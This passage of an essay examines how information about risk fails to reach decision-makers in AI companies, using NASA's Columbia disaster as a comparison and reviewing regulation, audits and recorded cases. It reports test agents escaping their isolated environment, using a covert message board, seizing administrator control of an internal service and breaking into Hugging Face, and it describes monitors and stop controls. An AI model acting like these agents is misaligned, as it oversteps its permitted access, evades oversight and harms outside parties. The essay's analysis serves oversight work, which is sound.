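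Barkett and colleagues also concede that the AI safety community is much more aware of these dangers than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. The major companies employ large safety teams, and several warn the public about the risks of their own work. Barkett and colleagues still argue that awareness is not enough if the organization's structure stays the same, though they admit this is hard to verify. NASA's history gives their argument some support. The agency had the Rogers Commission's report on Challenger, including its criticism of isolated management at Marshall, for more than 16 years before it lost Columbia.

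The technology industry also has a working method for getting bad news to decision-makers. In site reliability engineering, which large technology companies use to keep their services running, managers agree in advance on an "error budget", the amount of failure they will tolerate. If a service exceeds it, engineers can hold back new features. Kroll and colleagues explain that managers can often override the limit, but that doing so is deliberately burdensome and requires a review afterwards.

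The method shows that software companies can connect information about risk to launch decisions. But downtime is easy to measure and costs the company money, so managers have their own reasons to respect the limit. A rare and ambiguous sign of dangerous behaviour is hard to measure and does not cost the company money in the same way. Kroll and colleagues think that outside pressure, such as regulation, may be needed where a company's own interests do not favour restraint.

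### The case for keeping secrets

AI companies also have good reasons to restrict information. The most important secret is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that thieves have taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and they think there have probably been many more cases that are not public.

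In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organization, identified 38 ways an attacker could steal an AI company's model weights. They recommended keeping the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Limiting access leaves fewer employees who could leak the weights and fewer accounts that an intruder could use to take them.

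OpenAI has restricted access to internal information as well as to its model weights. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had limited employees' access to information about sensitive algorithms and new products. During the development of OpenAI's o1 model, only staff admitted to the project could discuss it in shared offices.

These two kinds of compartmentalization affect safety differently. A safety reviewer rarely needs a copy of the weights, so a company can restrict access to them without hiding much that the reviewer should know. Rules about who may discuss a project can do more damage. In the hypothetical case, a security analyst who did not know that the agent existed would have no reason to connect a strange login to it. The analyst might also keep quiet about the login because the suspect could be a colleague. Secrecy caused a similar problem for Columbia's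 managers, who had to judge the value of military images without the clearance to know about them.

A company can reduce this problem by clearing a few people to see everything relevant to a risk. Merging companies already use "clean teams", whose members see both sides' confidential information but take no part in decisions where it would create a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for auditors, who could work on company premises or on monitored computers. Software also exists that lets outsiders test a model without seeing its confidential details, but Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute had tried one such system only on small models that were not in public use.

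### Who has to put the pieces together?

The most detailed requirements for dividing responsibility are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). The chapter is for companies that make the most advanced models. It is optional, since companies can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The European Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on these models were due to begin on 2 August 2026.

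Companies that sign up must define who is responsible for managing systemic risk, the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. They can meet this requirement by assigning four roles:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and product development manage the risks that their work creates.
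- **Support and monitoring:** another executive, such as a chief risk officer, carries out risk assessments and must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** an internal auditor or similar person checks that the arrangements are adequate.

The chief risk officer is the obvious person to make the kind of integrated risk assessment that NASA lacked. Signatories must also give people in such roles suitable resources, including access to information. In the hypothetical case, the chief risk officer could ask for all three reports but would first have to know they existed. The provisions on responsibility do not require the security team to report a login it considers harmless.

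A chief risk officer without influence would not help much either. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a person assigned to argue the other side had little effect when the rest of the group saw the role as a formality. They argue that critics also need independence, relevant information and protection from retaliation.

OpenAI has split up the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models. The Next Web's article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reported that the judgement now belongs to senior people, whom OpenAI has not named, in the teams releasing the product. Under the Code, such people can own a risk, but someone who does not run research or products should also monitor it.

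California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets internal reporting rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must provide an anonymous channel for employees who believe in good faith that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The company must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and share reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter.

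This channel would do little in the first version of the hypothetical case, where nobody believes that the company is creating a substantial danger because each employee has only one ambiguous fact. The rules also cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude the product manager who received the customers' complaints. The channel would be more useful in the second version, where the chief executive overrules the head of safety, because the directors would eventually learn of the warning. But a quarterly report could reach them long after the launch.

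Brundage and colleagues also found that SB 53 leaves out harms such as emotional dependence on AI, while the EU Code partly covers them. A product team would probably see such harms first, in its users' complaints.

Brundage and colleagues propose that outside auditors examine the company as a whole. They describe four levels of assurance. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks or months on one AI system and largely accept what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the second level as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. An audit at that level would take months and might cost $1 million or more. Auditors would read decision records and escalation logs, which show how far up the hierarchy a concern went, and interview staff in safety, security, policy and product teams. They could then compare how the company makes decisions with what its policies require.

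These records could help distinguish information that never reached decision-makers from advice they overruled, which public resignations cannot do reliably. The problem would be in the reporting line if an escalation log showed that a warning had stopped with a team leader, but not if it showed that the chief executive had read the warning.

Auditors could form stovepipes of their own, because few organizations have all the necessary expertise and specialists would have to share the work. Each auditor may also see only part of the operation, to protect company secrets. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to combine the findings and take responsibility for the whole audit. The lead auditor would also see the results of any separate security assessment, to avoid missing problems that involve both conventional security and risks specific to AI.

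In the hypothetical case, an audit lasting months would more likely explain the launch than prevent it. At the third level, auditors would have continuous access to internal communications about safety and security and would review major decisions as the company made them. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought this might be possible by early 2027 if companies and others soon began investing heavily in it.

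## What recorded cases in AI companies show, 2022 to 2026

Outsiders cannot read AI companies' escalation logs, so they reconstruct these cases from news reports, former employees' accounts and company statements. The record is fullest for one incident at OpenAI in July 2026. For the other cases, it often shows that someone lacked information but not where in the company that information stopped being passed on.

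### GPT-4 in India and OpenAI's directors

In 2022 OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. Kevin Roose reported in the *New York Times* in June 2024 that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. His source, Daniel Kokotajlo, had heard this from others at OpenAI. Microsoft first denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. It later confirmed that Bing had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

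People at Microsoft therefore knew something that the reviewers should have known, so this is a case of information not being passed on. Kokotajlo also said that the joint safety board learned of the tests from reports of Bing behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider release. If his second-hand account is right, the board received a warning and did not act on it.

OpenAI's directors learned of the tests in India by chance. According to Keach Hagey in the *Wall Street Journal* in March 2025, an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the tests. Hagey also reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for the documents and found that the safety board had approved only one.

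Toner voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In May 2024 she said on *The TED AI Show* podcast that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. She also said that Altman had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection. Bret Taylor, by then chair of OpenAI's board, replied that an outside law firm had found that concerns about product safety were not the reason for Altman's removal. His reply does not settle whether Altman had given the directors accurate information.

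If Toner is right, the barrier was between the chief executive and the directors, not between two teams. Closer contact between safety and product staff would not have helped directors who depended on one person for information about both. The claim about three approvals does not fit any of the four kinds of failure seen on Columbia's last flight, because the directors did receive information, but it was wrong.

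### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, some of the AI agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI staff had seen related behaviour well before the break-in. The table draws on OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and a longer technical report OpenAI published the same day.

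| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | OpenAI has not said |
| 27 June | Responders traced suspicious network activity to a hacking test whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal software service | Took the service offline, blocked the known weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July |
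| 19–20 July | An alert led responders to the agents' activity and then to its connection with Hugging Face | Stopped the tests and informed Hugging Face |

The response on 5 July comes closest to stovepiping. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for it did not know about the message board or what the agents' communication meant. Yet one team had seen the board in late May, and responders had connected it to a hacking test eight days before the response. The leaders treated the outage as a security breach and had the service rebuilt, which unintentionally erased the message board. Agents created a new one on 8 July and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

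The decision on 27 June was a different kind of failure, because the on-call staff had received a warning and had the important facts, but judged that the test could continue. They might have decided differently if they had known that another team had seen similar behaviour a month earlier, but OpenAI has not said whether they knew.

OpenAI has not named the team that noticed the agents in May or said whom it told. The warning may have stopped with that team, reached someone who dismissed it, or been passed on without anyone explaining why it mattered. The company says it is still reviewing how its staff detected and responded to the early signs. Its summary says some of them "should have triggered an earlier response", while the technical report uses "could have".

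Some of the danger was not known at the time. OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But it improved its monitoring with hindsight, so the estimate may not apply to the monitors it had in early July.

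Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. Nobody at OpenAI realized that its own models might be responsible until three days later, after an alert about a different part of the agents' activity.

Independent investigators have not filled these gaps. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine only the events of the incident from 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the signs in May and June and the response on 5 July. The security company CrowdStrike helped to validate OpenAI's key findings, but it was working for OpenAI's lawyers. Most of what is known about who received the early warnings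 therefore comes from OpenAI, which missed them.

### What OpenAI changed after the incident

OpenAI concluded that its agents' behaviour did not fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incidents, and that recognizing it could take several teams of specialists. The same problem arose in the hypothetical case of the agent that looked for passwords. In August the company said it would centralize its incident response. A new protocol was to define which behaviour staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may stop a test or approve its restart.

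Automated alerts now go to both researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, the people on call should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If such a rule had covered the alert of 27 June, uncertainty would have been a reason to stop the test. Columbia's engineers, by contrast, had to show a "mandatory need" before they could get pictures.

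OpenAI's monitoring was tested again on 20 September, when an agent in training sent questions to an outside chatbot through a gap in the company's network controls. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞, says the monitors detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. Staff stopped the job after two and a half hours, so most of the delay came after the warning had reached a person. The 30-minute rule may not have applied, because it covers only the most severe alerts. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause.

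Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that any OpenAI employee can now refer a suspected case of model misconduct to the safety and alignment teams. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Employees who want a case disclosed but are overruled can take it to senior leaders. By November, the Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, was settling disagreements about publication.

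This would have given the team that saw the message board in May an obvious place to report it. But it depends on someone recognizing that an event is worth reporting, and its main purpose is to decide what the public should know. A test could keep running while the reviewers considered a case.

OpenAI does not attribute the six incidents to divided teams. Kai Chen, a research lead on its alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked sufficient security controls and that its models had improved faster than it expected. Both are plausible explanations for misconduct that nobody noticed, but neither explains why the May and June warnings did not influence the decision to resume testing in July.

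### The disputed end of the preparedness team

The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated the report for The Next Web and added an OpenAI spokesperson's denial the next day. The leaders responsible for cyber risks, biological and chemical risks, and AI's ability to improve itself all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report.

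In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks. Constantin concluded that no single team now sees the whole picture, but in OpenAI's version Jain can still combine the findings. That would depend on what the leaders tell Jain, and on whether Jain also hears from the company's own security staff, whom OpenAI's statement did not mention.

The reorganization cannot explain the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened earlier in July. Neither account identifies a warning that failed to reach the right people because of the reorganization, so the case is not evidence of any of the four kinds of failure. It shows a possible cause of future stovepiping and a disagreement about the company's current structure.

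### What outside evaluators may know

METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents had gaps in coverage, and OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

METR also examined Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In November 2026, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR had access to internal data, but before publication Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic argued that the details could help other developers speed up their own work. There is a safety argument for this deliberate compartmentalization if faster progress elsewhere would increase the danger, but it also means that readers can't check METR's work properly.

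The public record does not show how the understatement came about. The August report may have been written without figures that Anthropic's researchers had, which would be a failure to pass on information. Or its writers may have had the figures and interpreted them differently, in which case better communication between teams would have changed little.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its own interests before safety. Contact with METR became part of the dispute. Even if OpenAI's account is right, enforcing a legitimate confidentiality rule can make the remaining employees more cautious about what they tell colleagues or evaluators.

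The reported facts do not show which information was at issue or whether a safety warning failed to reach anyone, so the dismissals alone are not evidence of stovepiping. If they make employees more cautious, they could lead to more cases like Rodney Rocha's unsent e-mail.

In November, OpenAI announced that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would work as embedded assessors. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes protocols for publication, disputes and discussions with employees. Clear protocols could let staff speak to assessors without guessing what they are allowed to reveal. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found that the pilot program appeared much more restrictive.

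### A committee or a single owner

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, the company now treats research, use by its own employees and public release as separate stages. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. Before release, staff also review the alerts raised while employees were using the model, so that what one group noticed can inform another group's decision.

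Other measures address dangers that people don't notice or are slow to act on. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI monitors all internal uses in which a model has access to tools. A central "Control Room" can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher's own program has no way to stop it. This would make a test easier to halt, but someone still has to decide to halt it.

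OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is the body best placed to make an integrated risk assessment. Under the company's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects its recommendations, and a committee of directors oversees those decisions. According to 日本時事新聞, the group can also examine decisions at each of the three stages.

With a single owner of risk, one named person would have to bring the findings together, and every team would know whom to tell. In a committee, each member may assume that a colleague has followed up a warning. But committee members bring more kinds of expertise and can correct one another. A single owner could also become the only source of information for the people above, as Toner says Altman was for OpenAI's directors.

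The difference in authority may matter more than the number of people. The Technical Engineering Authority that the Columbia Board recommended would have made its own binding decisions. OpenAI's group makes recommendations to leaders who are also responsible for the company's research and products. Those leaders could reject even a complete and accurate warning.

OpenAI has also proposed written safety documentation as a condition for continuing to train its most advanced models by reinforcement learning, which works by trial and error. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) describes full safety cases as an aspiration. Such a document could bring scattered findings together if someone were responsible for making it complete.

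Before testing resumed on 7 July, a single owner could have asked every team whether it had already seen the agents behave strangely. A committee could have done the same if one of its members had known about the message board or thought to ask. In its August plan, OpenAI promises to settle who can approve a restart, but that person or group will also need to know what other teams have seen.
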